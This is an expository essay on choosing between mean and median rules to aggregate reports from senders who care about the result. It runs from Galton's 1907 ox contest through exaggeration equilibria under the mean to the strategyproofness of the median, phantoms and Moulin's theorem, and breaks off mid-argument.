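# Mean and Median Rules for Combining Many Strategic Reports

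## The problem of combining reports from senders who care about the result

An aggregation rule is a fixed formula that turns several reported numbers into one result. A jury setting damages needs such a rule, as does a panel scoring a skater or a program merging forecasts from several AI agents. The two most familiar rules are the mean, which divides the sum of the reports by their number, and the median, which takes the middle report. If the senders have no stake in the result, choosing between the two is a statistical question. But senders often do have a stake, and then the rule affects the reports themselves, because anyone who knows the rule can work out which number is best for them to send.

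### Galton's letters

The English statistician Francis Galton discussed the choice between mean and median in *Nature* in early 1907. His *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) analyzed a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence for a card on which to guess the weight of a fat ox after slaughter and dressing. The best guesses won prizes. Galton later borrowed the cards, discarded thirteen as defective or illegible, and put the other 787 in order. By his count, the middle guess was 1207 lb and the ox weighed 1198 lb, so the middle guess was 0.8 percent too high.

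Galton chose the middle card, the median, because every other estimate is "condemned as too low or too high by a majority of the voters". If someone proposes a figure above the median as the crowd's verdict, more than half of the cards have lower figures, so a majority would reject it as too high. A majority would likewise reject any figure below the median as too low.

A week before the ox article, Galton had made the same case about money in a letter titled "One Vote, One Value". Karl Pearson's biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* (1924), gives the letter's two examples: a jury assessing damages, and a council or committee choosing a sum for some purpose. Galton argued that each voter should have equal authority, whereas the average, in a phrase Pearson quotes in the chapter *Statistical Investigations*, "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". In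 a 1908 memoir, excerpted at length in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?*, Galton again argued that the further one juror's figure lies from the average of the rest, the more it changes the result. In a group of n, a report at distance d from the average of the others moves the mean by d/n, so doubling the distance doubles the effect.

Galton (1907) gave a second argument for the median in *Ballot Box*, replying to a reader named Hooker who had asked why the ox article left out the mean. He argued that deleting any one value shifts the median by only half a place in the order, while in a short series it may shift the mean a great deal. Near the middle of the ox cards, about forty guesses lay within 7 lb, so half a place came to a small fraction of a pound. Galton thought this was an independent reason for juries and councils to adopt the median openly.

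The same reply gave the mean of the cards as 1197 lb. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) checked Galton's worksheets and found errors in both the published median and the published weight of the ox. The middle card read 1208 lb and the ox weighed 1197 lb, so the mean was exactly right and the median was 11 lb too high. One contest settles little. The low guesses lay further from the middle than the high ones did, and they happened to pull the mean down to the true weight. Galton's main argument for the median concerned which figure can fairly represent a group, so it did not depend on the median's accuracy. Popular retellings that report only the mean, such as James Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004), leave this argument out.

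The contestants guessing the ox's weight at Plymouth had no reason to misreport their opinions, but a juror may have one. A contestant could win a prize for a card close to the true weight and had nothing to gain from moving the crowd's figure, which nobody had yet worked out. Galton remarked that the judgments were "unbiassed by passion". A juror who wants heavy damages cares mainly about the jury's figure, so he may write down an unreasonable number on purpose, even if he is a reasonable person. Galton's phrase about cranks described people who hold unreasonable opinions, but Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, apply it to people who exaggerate on purpose. In their example, an office sets its air conditioning to the average of everyone's requests, so a worker who would like it slightly warmer has a reason to ask for it much warmer.

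### Five senders on a scale from 0 to 100

The running example is Galton's council, in which five members must set a grant between 0 and 100 pounds. Their preferred amounts are 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90 pounds.

A *sender* is a person, organization or program that submits a report and cares about the result, such as each member of the council. The *report* is the number the sender submits, such as 70 written on a slip of paper. A sender's *peak* is the result that sender likes best, so the five peaks are the five sums above. A sender's report can differ from its peak. For example, the member whose peak is 70 can write 100. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) defines an *aggregation rule* as a function that assigns one collective value to every admissible list of individual values. "Adopt the lowest report" is one such rule.

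If all five members report their peaks, the *mean* is (10 + 20 + 30 + 70 + 90)/5 = 44. The *median* is 30, the third of the five reports in order. These numbers illustrate Galton's voting argument. Three members want less than 44, so a majority would vote that sum down. Two members want less than 30 and two want more, so neither group has a majority to change it.

The median minimizes the total distance to the reports, which is 130 pounds at the median of 30 and 144 at the mean of 44. The mean minimizes the total of the squared distances, which is 4,720 at 44 and 5,700 at 30. Squaring gives more weight to members whose reports are farther away.

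Galton's remark about deleted values needs more care in so small a group. As he described, removing the report of 90 moves the median less than the mean: the median falls from 30 to 25, the midpoint of the two middle reports, while the mean falls from 44 to 32.5. But removing the report of 10 raises the median to 50 and the mean only to 52.5. Removing a report moves the median by half a place, which is a small change only where reports lie close together, and nobody on this council reports anything between 30 and 70. Taking the midpoint is only a convention for even numbers of reports, and an unfortunate one when senders care about the result, because with two reports the midpoint is the mean. Dietrich and List mention alternatives, such as always taking the lower of the two middle values.

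What senders do depends on what they want, and most of the theory assumes that they have *single-peaked preferences*, meaning that a result gets worse for a sender as it moves away from their preferred result, the peak, in either direction. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) defines this to mean that a sender who compares two results on the same side of the peak prefers the nearer one. The member with peak 30 must therefore prefer 40 to 60. The definition does not settle whether that member prefers 20 or 50, which lie on opposite sides of the peak, and it does not require the loss to grow in proportion to the distance. It excludes some ordinary preferences. If the grant is for a bridge that costs 80 pounds, a member's preferences may have two peaks, at 0 and 80, with 40 the worst outcome because it pays for only half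 a bridge.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of reports such that no single sender can gain by changing its own. Suppose the council uses the median and all five members write 50. The result is 50, and no member can change it alone, so these reports are a Nash equilibrium even though three members would prefer a smaller grant. Louis and colleagues point out that any result can arise from a Nash equilibrium in this way under the median. Equilibrium alone is therefore weak evidence that a result reflects what the senders want.

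A rule is *strategyproof* if no sender can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. This is a much stronger requirement, and Jennings and colleagues explain that it is attractive because a sender can know that honesty is best without having correct beliefs about the others. The mean is not strategyproof. If the member with peak 70 writes 100, the result rises from 44 to 50, which that member prefers. Under the median, the same member cannot gain by misreporting, because any report of 30 or more leaves the result at 30 and any lower report moves it further from 70. This example covers only one member in one situation, but the general proof for the median covers every sender and every list of reports.

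People do not always misreport when a rule gives them a chance to gain by it. Dietrich and List note that this depends on how much they know about the others' judgments and on whether they care about being truthful as well as about the result. A designer who counts on honest reports under such a rule is relying on the people, because the rule itself does nothing to discourage misreporting.

### Honest error, interest, and fault or malice

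Suppose the council's clerk receives a slip that reads 100. Its writer may have misjudged what the project needs, or may want 70 and have written 100 to pull the result up. The writer may also have meant 10 and added a zero by mistake, or may be playing a prank or trying to wreck the decision. Neither the clerk, who sees only the number, nor any rule that uses only the numbers can tell these cases apart, even though a protection that helps in one case may be useless in another.

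The ox contest shows honest error in nearly pure form. Independent errors tend to cancel when guesses are averaged, which makes the mean useful. Pearson observes that the median has a larger probable error (an old measure of how widely an estimate scatters) than the mean, which discouraged statisticians from using it on carefully recorded data. Dietrich and List prove that the probability that the median is exactly right approaches 1 as the group grows, if people judge independently and with the same chances of error, and each has a better than even chance of not guessing too high and likewise of not guessing too low. They call these assumptions very unrealistic. The weak point is independence, because people who rely on the same misleading evidence make the same mistakes. If a thick coat makes the ox look heavier to everyone, neither the mean nor the median will correct for it, and adding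 more guessers will not help much.

Senders who care about the result choose their errors with the rule in mind. Statistical theory, as Louis and colleagues stress, typically assumes that the process generating the data does not depend on how the data will later be summarized. Interested senders break that assumption. Their misreports may not cancel out, and they change when the rule changes, so a designer cannot judge a new rule by running it on reports collected under the old one. Protection against these misreports has to work through senders' incentives, and strategyproofness is the strictest form of such protection.

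Faulty and malicious reports need a different remedy. Galton met a mild version of this problem in the thirteen unusable cards, and he credited the sixpenny fee with keeping practical jokers away. Incentives for honesty do not help with a broken sensor, which has no preferred result, or with a saboteur, who may care only about doing damage. The rule must instead limit how far a few reports can move the result, whatever they contain. The mean of an unbounded quantity has no such limit. Replacing one of the 787 cards with a guess of 1,000,000 lb would have raised the mean by about 1,270 lb, more than doubling it, while the median would have moved at most to the next guess in ranked order.

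The median does well against both interested senders and wild numbers, but some rules protect against only one of these. If a council always adopts the first member's report, its rule is strategyproof, because that member gets exactly what they report and nobody else's report matters. However, the rule has no defense against an error in that one report. Rules that discard the highest and lowest reports and average the rest limit the harm from a few absurd numbers, but Louis and colleagues show that they leave senders with strong reasons to exaggerate unless they discard everything except the median.

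### Senders with a peak and experts with a bias

The council members disagree about what they want, but members of an expert panel may also disagree about what is true, which calls for a different model. The panel is estimating t, the true value of some quantity, such as the cost of repairing a bridge. Each expert has some evidence about t and wants the panel's figure to be t + b, where b is that expert's *bias*. An expert with b = 0 wants the figure to be accurate, while an engineer who hopes to win the repair contract might have b = 10.

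If the engineer's own survey suggests a cost of 60, the engineer initially wants the panel to say 70, just like the council member whose peak is 70. The council member still wants 70 after reading every slip. But after learning that four competent colleagues all arrived at 40, the engineer may lower the estimate of t to 45 and then want the panel to say 55. The engineer's bias is still 10, but the preferred result has changed because it depends on information that other people hold.

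In their analysis of manipulation, Dietrich and List assume that each panel member wants the collective figure to move toward his or her own judgment, which makes that judgment the member's peak. This is a fair description of an expert who is sure of being right, but not of one who would gladly learn from the rest of the panel. Louis and colleagues recall a 1996 result of Austen-Smith and Banks that even unbiased jurors, who all want the correct verdict, may do better by voting against their own private impressions. Under the median, honesty is always best for senders whose peaks stay fixed, but this guarantee does not automatically extend to experts who would change their minds if they saw one another's evidence.

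## Why averaging rewards exaggeration, and more so in larger groups

Under the mean, the council member whose peak is 70 gains by writing 100, and would gain even more by writing a larger number if the rules allowed it. Suppose for now that senders may write any number, even a negative one. Then a sender who knows the other reports can work out exactly what to write.

### The best report under the mean

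Let p be the sender's peak, n the number of senders and S the sum of the other reports. A report of r makes the mean (r + S)/n. Setting this equal to p and solving for r gives the sender's *best response*, the report that serves the sender best given what the others report:

r = n·p − S

The member who wants 90 faces honest reports of 10, 20, 30 and 70, which add up to 130. That member's best response is 5 × 90 − 130 = 320, which brings the mean to exactly 90. The exaggeration is 230 pounds, five times the gap between 90 and the honest mean of 44, because each report has a weight of 1/n in the mean and a member must add n pounds to a report to move the mean by one pound. In a council of 500 with the same honest mean, a member who wanted 90 would have to add 23,000 pounds.

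The other members can make the same calculation. In the table, each column after the first shows every member's best response to the previous column.

| Peak (honest report) | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −160 | −330 |
| 20 | −100 | −220 |
| 30 | −40 | −110 |
| 70 | 200 | 330 |
| 90 | 320 | 550 |
| **Mean: 44** | **44** | **44** |

The exaggerations cancel in every round, so the members report ever more extreme numbers and the result stays at 44. They never reach a Nash equilibrium, because any member can move the mean to any number by changing their own report. A member is therefore content only when the result equals their own peak, and one result cannot equal five different peaks.

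### Experts with different biases

Much the same happens when experts want to bias the result. *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2015) studies a panel in which each expert investigates one part of a question and the right answer is the average of the parts. One example is a faculty committee rating a job candidate, with one member assessing research, another teaching, and so on. Each expert learns their own part exactly and wants the panel's figure to exceed the true average by a bias b, which may be negative. Everyone on the panel knows everyone's bias.

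If the others report honestly, an expert with bias b on a panel of n does best by adding n·b to their own finding. With b = 2, that means adding 10 on a panel of five and 1,000 on a panel of 500, although in both cases the expert wants to move the panel's figure by only 2.

Each person's exaggeration need not grow with the group. Suppose five experts all have a bias of 2. Together their reports must contain 10 too much, and if each adds 2, they all get what they want and nobody has a reason to change. In a group of 500, the total distortion is 1,000, but an equal share is still 2. Unequal shares are also equilibria, including the one in which a single expert adds everything. Exaggeration per person becomes extreme only when one expert acts alone or when the experts try to move the average in different directions.

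Rausser and colleagues assume that all the biases differ. In their formula, an expert's best report is their own finding, plus n·b, plus the total amount by which they expect the others to understate, which the paper calls *counter-exaggeration*. Take two experts with biases of 2 and −2. If the first expects the second to be honest, the first adds 4. The second then subtracts 8, of which 4 serves their own bias and 4 offsets the first expert's exaggeration. The first responds by adding 12, the second by subtracting 16, and so on without end. In an equilibrium, the total distortion would have to equal both n times the first expert's bias and n times the second's, which is impossible when the biases differ. Rausser and colleagues therefore conclude that no equilibrium in non-random reports exists if experts may report any number.

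A form of counter-exaggeration also occurs in online reviewing. Rausser and colleagues cite a reputation-management company that advises burying false bad reviews under an overwhelming majority of good ones.

### What limits on reports do

Most real scales have ends, and in this model the ends stop the escalation. Suppose that two experts have biases of 4 and −4, that each one's finding is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and that reports must stay in that range. The formula then gives an equilibrium in which the first expert adds 40 and the second subtracts 40, or as much as the scale allows. The exaggeration stops at 40 because the floor at 0 keeps the second expert from understating as much as they would like. On average, the floor raises that expert's report by 8 and therefore the mean by 4, which is the increase the first expert wants.

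Exaggeration loses information. The first expert reports 100 for every finding above 60, so findings of 65 and 95 have the same effect on the result. Below 60 the misreporting does little harm, since the second expert expects the extra 40 and offsets it. Rausser and colleagues prove that at most one expert on a panel can avoid this problem, and that all the others report an end of the scale with some probability.

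A wider scale leads experts to exaggerate more, but it need not change the mean. If the two experts may report anything from −50 to 150, each exaggerates by up to 90 instead of 40, and the first expert still sends the highest possible report for every finding above 60. With findings of 70 and 50, for example, the reports are 100 and 10 on the narrow scale and 150 and −40 on the wide one, and the mean is 55 both times. Rausser and colleagues prove that widening the scale does not change the result for panels whose biases are symmetric around zero, provided that the scale already covers every possible finding. If it does not, widening it makes every expert better off. They take this as an argument for free speech on such panels, though in some other models a narrower scale improves the mean.

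A limit at one end is enough for an equilibrium. Prices, for instance, have a floor at zero and often no ceiling. With a floor but no ceiling, the expert with the largest upward bias can always report a higher number to offset the others' understatement, and on average gets exactly the result they want. The expert with the most negative bias does worst.

The council, whose members know one another's peaks, is simpler. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) analyzes the mean when senders have single-peaked preferences and reports must lie between 0 and 1 (here, 0 and 100). A sender who wants a higher result can gain by reporting more unless they already report 100, and one who wants a lower result can gain by reporting less unless they already report 0. In equilibrium, everyone whose peak is above the result therefore reports 100, and everyone whose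 peak is below it reports 0. If no two peaks coincide, at most one sender reports anything else, and the result equals that sender's peak.

We can find the result by starting with all five members at 0 and letting them switch to 100 in order, from the highest peak to the lowest. The member who wants 90 switches, raising the mean to 20. The member who wants 70 also switches, raising it to 40. The next member wants only 30 and stays at 0. Three members therefore report 0 and two report 100, and the result is 40, which is also the median of the five peaks together with the fixed numbers 20, 40, 60 and 80. If the middle member had wanted 45 instead of 30, they would have reported 25 and brought the mean to 45.

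Renault and Trannoy prove that the equilibrium result under the mean is unique. This makes the mean more predictable than the median, under which any result can arise in equilibrium. But the mean puts honest people at a disadvantage. If only the members at 70 and 90 exaggerate, the result is 52, while the three who told the truth wanted 30 or less.

A member writes a number strictly between 0 and 100 only if their peak falls in a window 100/n pounds wide, starting at the result they would get by writing 0. The window is 20 pounds wide in a council of five and 20 pence wide in a council of 500. Almost everyone in the larger council should therefore write 0 or 100, even though each member can move the result by at most 20 pence.

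Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, illustrate this behavior with a French training tax that firms had to pay but could direct to schools of their choice. Each school's share of the money was a weighted average of the firms' choices. Firms could split their payments, but they typically gave everything to one school, as the theory predicts. This was especially common among small firms, which may also have wanted to avoid paperwork.

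Laboratory evidence is mixed. Renault and Trannoy describe an experiment by Marchese and Montefiori in which people misreported only moderately, and the results fell between the honest and the strategic ones. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) had groups of five divide 100 units among three projects, and paid participants more the closer the result came to a peak assigned to them. Under the mean, participants tended to vote for extremes when it was easy to see that this was best. None of the 288 group results under the mean matched what honest votes would have produced, but only 8 matched the equilibrium that Puppe and Rollmann singled out as the most natural. One participant's miscalculation is enough to shift the average, so the theory predicts the direction of misreporting better than the exact result.

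### Can a clever receiver discount the exaggeration?

So far, a formula has averaged the reports at face value. Rausser and colleagues chose this assumption because many real institutions work that way. Their best-known case is LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark calculated from banks' own estimates of their borrowing costs. Charges of manipulation led to huge settlements. Rausser and colleagues noted that the reforms then under discussion included no method of inferring what the banks really knew from their quotes. An obvious objection to the argument so far is that a clever receiver would make this inference, and treat a report of 100 as coming from someone who probably wants 70.

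In Kawamura's *Communication for Public Goods* (2008), a decision maker, such as a local authority setting the level of a public service, hears from n people and then chooses whatever level seems best. The decision maker cannot promise in advance to follow a formula. Each person's peak is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale and is independent of the others. Each person's loss is the squared distance between the chosen level and their peak, and the decision maker wants to minimize the total loss. With a single sender there is no conflict, so the sender names their peak and the decision maker adopts it.

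With two or more senders, the decision maker's best choice is the average of the senders' expected peaks given their messages, so each sender again has a weight of 1/n. Suppose one of five senders has a peak of 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other four have peaks of 50 on average. If the decision maker believes an honest report of 70, this sender can expect a result of (70 + 4 × 50)/5 = 54. If the decision maker believes a report of 100, the expected result is 60, which the sender prefers. A sender with a peak of 30 has the same reason to claim a peak of 0. Only a sender whose peak is exactly 50 has no reason to exaggerate.

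If the decision maker learns that people who want 70 write 100, and so reads 100 as 70, a sender who wants 70 and writes 100 is back to an expected result of 54. That sender would rather send whatever message people who want 100 now send. Any way of reading the messages that recovered every sender's true peak would fail for the same reason, because a sender at 70 could always copy the message of someone with a more extreme peak. Kawamura therefore proves that for n of 2 or more, no equilibrium has messages that fully reveal the peaks. *Kohei Kawamura on designing and interpreting customer reviews* applies the same reasoning to star ratings. Readers discount a five-star review, so a mildly pleased customer has even more reason to give five stars.

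Some information still gets through. Suppose the decision maker asks each sender only whether their peak is above 50, and treats "yes" as 75 and "no" as 25, the averages of the two halves of the scale. With five senders, a "yes" leads to an expected result of 55 and a "no" to 45. Senders with peaks above 50 prefer 55 and those with peaks below 50 prefer 45, so they all answer truthfully. They can't exaggerate because the only answers are "yes" and "no". This equilibrium exists for every n.

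Finer scales are possible too, but senders make little use of the extra options. In the most informative equilibrium with five senders, everyone with a peak below about 47.2 sends the lowest message and everyone above about 52.8 sends the highest. Only senders in the narrow band between them use the other messages. This band shrinks as n grows, so the best available communication approaches a yes-or-no question. By Kawamura's formula, the band covers 17 percent of the scale with two senders, under 6 percent with five, and 0.05 percent with 500.

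That convergence depends on peaks being independent and equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, and on the decision maker knowing this. Kawamura points out that a decision maker who knows this distribution also knows that the average peak in a very large group will be close to 50, and could choose 50 without asking anybody. For one case in which the distribution is unknown, Kawamura shows that full revelation is still impossible and that the yes-or-no equilibrium still exists for every n, but finds the finer equilibria too complicated to work out. Kawamura (2013), in *Eliciting information from a large population*, adds that even an arbitrarily large survey cannot identify the true distribution of preferences. Since respondents exaggerate less when there are fewer of them, the decision maker may do better with a smaller sample.

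The yes-or-no question can also fail if senders are biased, for instance if a scientist's funder would profit from stricter rules. Kawamura lets such a sender want a result above their peak by a known amount b. On the scale from 0 to 100, the two-message equilibrium exists only if b is at most 50 − 25/n, which is 45 for five senders. Only a very large bias breaks it, though smaller ones move the dividing line away from 50. Kawamura (2007) explains in *Constrained Communication with Multiple Agents* that a sender with a low peak has reason to understate it because the response to any one message is weak, and that an upward bias partly offsets this incentive.

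If the council's clerk can commit to the median beforehand, senders with single-peaked preferences have no reason to exaggerate. In *Divide and Confer*, Best, Quigley and colleagues (2026) examine such commitments for a receiver who must accept or reject a proposal after hearing from many biased senders. They find that the receiver can benefit from having the information divided among many people, even though no sender can check another's report.

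### The case for the mean

Renault and Trannoy know that the mean rewards exaggeration but still defend it. Their first argument concerns fairness between honest senders. If one member comes to want 10 pounds more and another 10 pounds less, the two changes should arguably cancel. They prove that, when all senders have equal weight, the mean is the only rule that has this property and adopts any peak that everyone shares. The median doesn't account for the size of such changes, so they may not cancel. If the member at 30 moves up to 40 and the member at 90 moves down to 80, the mean of the peaks stays at 44 but the median rises from 30 to 40.

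Strategic reporting removes much of this advantage. If the member at 90 wanted 50 instead, the mean of honest reports would fall by 8, but in equilibrium that member would still report 100 and the result would stay at 40. The equilibrium depends mainly on how many members want more than the result, and hardly at all on how much more they want.

The second argument holds even when people report strategically. In a town where 60 percent of taxpayers want the whole school budget to go to one kind of school and 40 percent want it all to go to another, the median gives everything to the larger group. The mean divides the money 60 to 40, and nobody can gain by misreporting because everyone already reports an extreme. The mean can still help a minority in less divided groups. On the council, the median gives 30 and the equilibrium of the mean gives 40, which is closer to what the two members who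 want 70 and 90 prefer. Renault and Trannoy prove that switching to the mean helps a minority whenever its share of the total weight, here 40 percent, lies between the overall median peak and the minority's own median peak. They cite Bilodeau's argument that letting taxpayers in parts of Canada direct their property taxes to either public or Catholic schools has helped to limit conflict there.

However, a small minority can do worse under the mean than under the median. If the council's peaks were 55, 60, 65, 70 and 95, the median would be 65. Under the mean, the top three members would write 100 and the other two would write 0, so the result would be 60. That is worse for the member who wants 95. When votes are weighted by taxes paid, a poor minority runs the same risk.

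Renault and Trannoy show that in large groups, strategic reports can move the mean only a limited distance from what people want on average. Suppose that everyone has equal weight, and write the equilibrium result as a fraction y of the scale. Nearly everyone reports one end or the other, so a share y of the group reports the maximum, and these are the people whose peaks are above y. The average peak is lowest, at y × y, if they all have peaks just above y and everyone else wants 0. It is highest, at y × 1 + (1 − y) × y, if they all want the maximum and everyone else wants just under y. If the average peak is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, the result must therefore be between about 29 and 71. With the same average peak, the median could lie anywhere from 0 to 100.

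Renault and Trannoy find that this range lies wholly inside the median's whenever the average peak is between 25 and 75. This result compares worst cases, so in a particular group the median may still be closer to the average peak. In one of their examples, 60 percent of people have peaks spread evenly between 0 and 40, and the other 40 percent all want 40. The average peak is 28, the median is about 33 and the equilibrium of the mean is 40. The guarantee for the mean also becomes weak near the ends of the scale. With an average peak of 4, the equilibrium can be as high as 20, because people who want very little can report no lower than 0, while those who want 20 or more can report 100.

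## Why the median cannot be manipulated, and which other rules share this property

If the council's other members report honestly, every member can gain by misreporting under the mean, but none can under the median, which is 30. The member who wants 30 already has it. The members who want 70 and 90 could only lower the median by misreporting, and those who want 10 and 20 could only raise it, so any change would move it further from what they want.

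### The proof

The same reasoning covers any odd number of senders and any reports. Suppose a sender has peak p, and the median is m when this sender reports honestly. If p equals m, the sender has nothing to gain by changing the report. If p is above m, reporting another number above m leaves the median unchanged, and reporting a number below m either lowers the median or leaves it unchanged. A lower median is further from p on the same side, so a sender with single-peaked preferences likes it less. If p is below m, the same argument applies with the directions reversed. No other report can therefore do better than an honest one, whether the other senders are honest, strategic or careless.

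The economist Duncan Black published this result in 1948. In *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, Weymark (2011) credits him with showing that, for an odd number of voters, majority votes between pairs of alternatives select the median peak, and that this rule is strategyproof. Galton had relied on the majority argument in 1907 without stating the assumptions about preferences that it depends on. In *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences*, Alcalde-Unzu, Gallo and Vorsatz (2024) name Black as the first to discuss single-peakedness.

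Comparing the results a single member can bring about also shows how the median differs from the mean. If the others report 10, 20, 30 and 90, a member who wants 70 can obtain any median from 20 to 30, and an honest report of 70 produces 30, the best of these. Under the mean, with reports limited to the range from 0 to 100, the same member can obtain anything from 30 to 50, but an honest report produces only 44, while a report of 100 produces 50.

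The median is also *group-strategyproof*, which means that no group of senders can misreport together so that all of them gain. Suppose a group's misreports raise the median above 30, where it would otherwise be. The median cannot rise if only the reports already above it change, so at least one member of the group must have a peak of 30 or less and have reported more than 30. That member is worse off. On the council, the members who want 70 and 90 need help from one of the other three, each of whom would lose by giving it. Side payments, which the definition does not cover, would change this, since the two could pay the member who wants 30 to write 70.

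Under the median, an honest report never does worse than another report, but it often does no better. The member who wants 70 loses nothing by writing 100. The rule removes the reason to exaggerate but gives members no reason to be exact, so the clerk should not treat the slips as a reliable record of what members want. Still, in Puppe and Rollmann's experiment on dividing a budget, participants voted sincerely significantly more often under the median than under the mean.

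### What the proof takes for granted

The proof needs single-peaked preferences. Suppose the member who wants 90 pounds wants it for a bridge that costs exactly that much. This member thinks any smaller grant is wasted, and would rather waste 20 pounds than 30. An honest report of 90 gives a median of 30. A report of 0 changes the list to 0, 10, 20, 30 and 70, which lowers the median to 20, the outcome this member prefers.

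The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, states that if senders may have any preferences at all, a strategyproof rule with more than two possible results must be dictatorial, meaning that one fixed sender always gets their favorite among those results. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues describe cases where preferences are more restricted. When people choose a site for a prison along a road, each may have a worst location and prefer sites further from it in either direction. With such *single-dipped* preferences, a strategyproof rule can have at most two possible results. If every sender might have either single-peaked or single-dipped preferences, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite impossibility still holds.

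More is possible if the designer knows who has which kind of preference. For a dog park, dog owners might have a best location and people who dislike dogs a worst one. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues prove that every strategyproof rule then works in two steps. It first uses the owners' best locations to narrow the choice to one site or two neighboring ones. If two remain, it also uses the other group's worst locations to choose between them.

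Strategyproofness also does little to determine which equilibria exist. Nunez and Xefteris, in *Implementation via approval mechanisms*, point out that any unanimous announcement is an equilibrium of the median, even if all five council members write 100 when every one of them would prefer 90. Such an equilibrium is fragile, because each member could write their true peak at no risk, and if the three who want 30 or less did so, the result would drop to 30. But a group that follows a bad suggestion out of habit may stay there. The mean, by contrast, has a unique equilibrium result, and Renault and Trannoy note that no group of senders can jointly improve on it, but senders generally need to know something about what the others will write to find their best reports.

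The number of reports also matters, because averaging the two middle reports when the number is even brings back the incentive to exaggerate. If the member who wants 10 stays at home, the remaining reports are 20, 30, 70 and 90, and the result is 50. The member who wants 70 can then raise the result to 60 by reporting 90. Only senders who can affect one of the two middle reports have this incentive.

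One remedy is to always take the lower middle report. Black instead assumed that one of the voters could break ties. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) describes adding one fixed report at the middle of the scale, which favors neither high nor low results. With the reports 20, 30, 70 and 90 and a fixed 50, the median is 50. If the member who wants 70 reports 90 or 100 instead, the median is still 50.

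### Phantoms

A *phantom* is a fixed number that the designer chooses in advance and adds to the reports before taking the median. The name comes from a 1983 paper by Border and Jordan, who thought of such numbers as the peaks of imaginary voters. The proof of strategyproofness still holds with phantoms, since each is equivalent to a sender whose report never changes. With n senders and n − 1 phantoms, there are 2n − 1 numbers in total, an odd count, so there is always a single middle number. A rule of this kind is called a *generalized median*.

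For the council, the designer adds four phantoms to the five reports, and the result is the median of the nine numbers. Different phantoms can produce quite different rules.

| Phantoms | Result with peaks 10, 20, 30, 70, 90 | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | Adopts the lowest report |
| 0, 0, 0, 100 | 20 | Adopts the second-lowest report |
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | 30 | Adopts the ordinary median |
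| 0, 100, 100, 100 | 70 | Adopts the second-highest report |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 90 | Adopts the highest report |
| 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40 | Keeps a default of 40 unless all five want more or all five want less |
| 0, 40, 40, 100 | 40 | Keeps a default of 40 unless at least four want more or at least four want less |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 40 | Requires more supporters for larger grants |

All of these rules are strategyproof, even the one that adopts the highest report. Under that rule, no member gains by exaggerating. The member who wants 90 gets it by reporting 90 and would get too much by reporting more, while the others can only raise the result further above their own peaks.

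The phantoms determine how many supporters each amount needs. The result reaches an amount x when at least n of the 2n − 1 numbers are x or more, so each phantom at or above x reduces by one the number of senders who must ask for at least x. With two phantoms at 0 and two at 100, every amount above 0 needs three supporters out of five. With phantoms at 0, 40, 40 and 100, an amount up to 40 needs only two supporters, and any larger amount needs four. A designer can therefore protect an existing budget from narrow majorities by placing phantoms at that amount, without giving anyone a reason to misreport.

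### Moulin's theorem

In 1980 Hervé Moulin proved that, under fairly mild conditions, no other strategyproof rules exist for single-peaked preferences. The number of phantoms depends on the exact conditions.

A rule is *anonymous* if the result does not change when two senders exchange preferences. It is *peaks-only* if it ignores everything about preferences except the peaks, such as whether a sender with a peak of 40 would rather have 0 or 100. It is *efficient* if there is never another result that everyone prefers. With single-peaked preferences, an efficient result must lie between the lowest and highest peaks.

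Moulin proved that a rule is strategyproof, anonymous and dependent only on peaks if and only if it takes the median of the n reports and n + 1 phantoms. Requiring efficiency as well reduces the number of phantoms to n − 1. Weymark extends the theorem from the entire number line to any set of at least two possible results, such as whole pounds or a list of grades, and also gives versions that do not require anonymity.

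| Conditions in addition to strategyproofness | Form of the rule | Numbers to choose for five senders |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity, peaks only | Median of n reports and n + 1 phantoms | 6 |
| Anonymity, efficiency | Median of n reports and n − 1 phantoms | 4 |
| Peaks only | One number for each subset of senders | 32 |
| Efficiency | The same, with two of the numbers fixed at the ends of the scale | 30 |

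The two extra phantoms in the first row allow the designer to overrule a unanimous group. Suppose a charity's statutes require the council's grant to be between 25 and 60 pounds. The designer can place three phantoms at 25 and three at 60. The result is then the ordinary median if it lies between 25 and 60, and otherwise the nearer limit. If all five members want 10, they get 25, which is inefficient for them. If all six phantoms are at 40, they outnumber the senders and the result is always 40. Neither design is efficient. An efficient rule must have one phantom at each end of the scale, and since these two cancel in the median, n − 1 remain.

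Weymark shows that a strategyproof rule depends only on peaks if and only if the range of possible results has no gaps. Efficiency guarantees that there are no gaps, so the second row does not list peaks only as a separate condition. In *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011) add that continuity can replace the peaks-only condition, as Ching proved in 1997. They also give an example of a rule that the condition excludes. In essence, the clerk asks each member to choose between 0 and 100 and adopts the majority's choice. Nobody can gain by lying, and the rule treats everyone alike, but two members with the same peak of 40 may choose differently, so the result depends on more than the peaks. The rule is also inefficient, because if all five members want 50, they still get 0 or 100.

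Moulin observed that his theorems still hold if strategyproofness is replaced with group-strategyproofness. Later work found the general reason, which is that with single-peaked preferences, if no individual can manipulate a rule, no group can manipulate it either. A designer who wants protection from groups that collude without side payments can therefore keep every rule in the table.

### Why no other rules qualify

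A short argument, based on the approach of Jennings and colleagues, shows where the phantoms come from. They look at what a rule does when each person reports one end of the scale or the other. The argument starts with any strategyproof, anonymous rule that uses only the five reported numbers.

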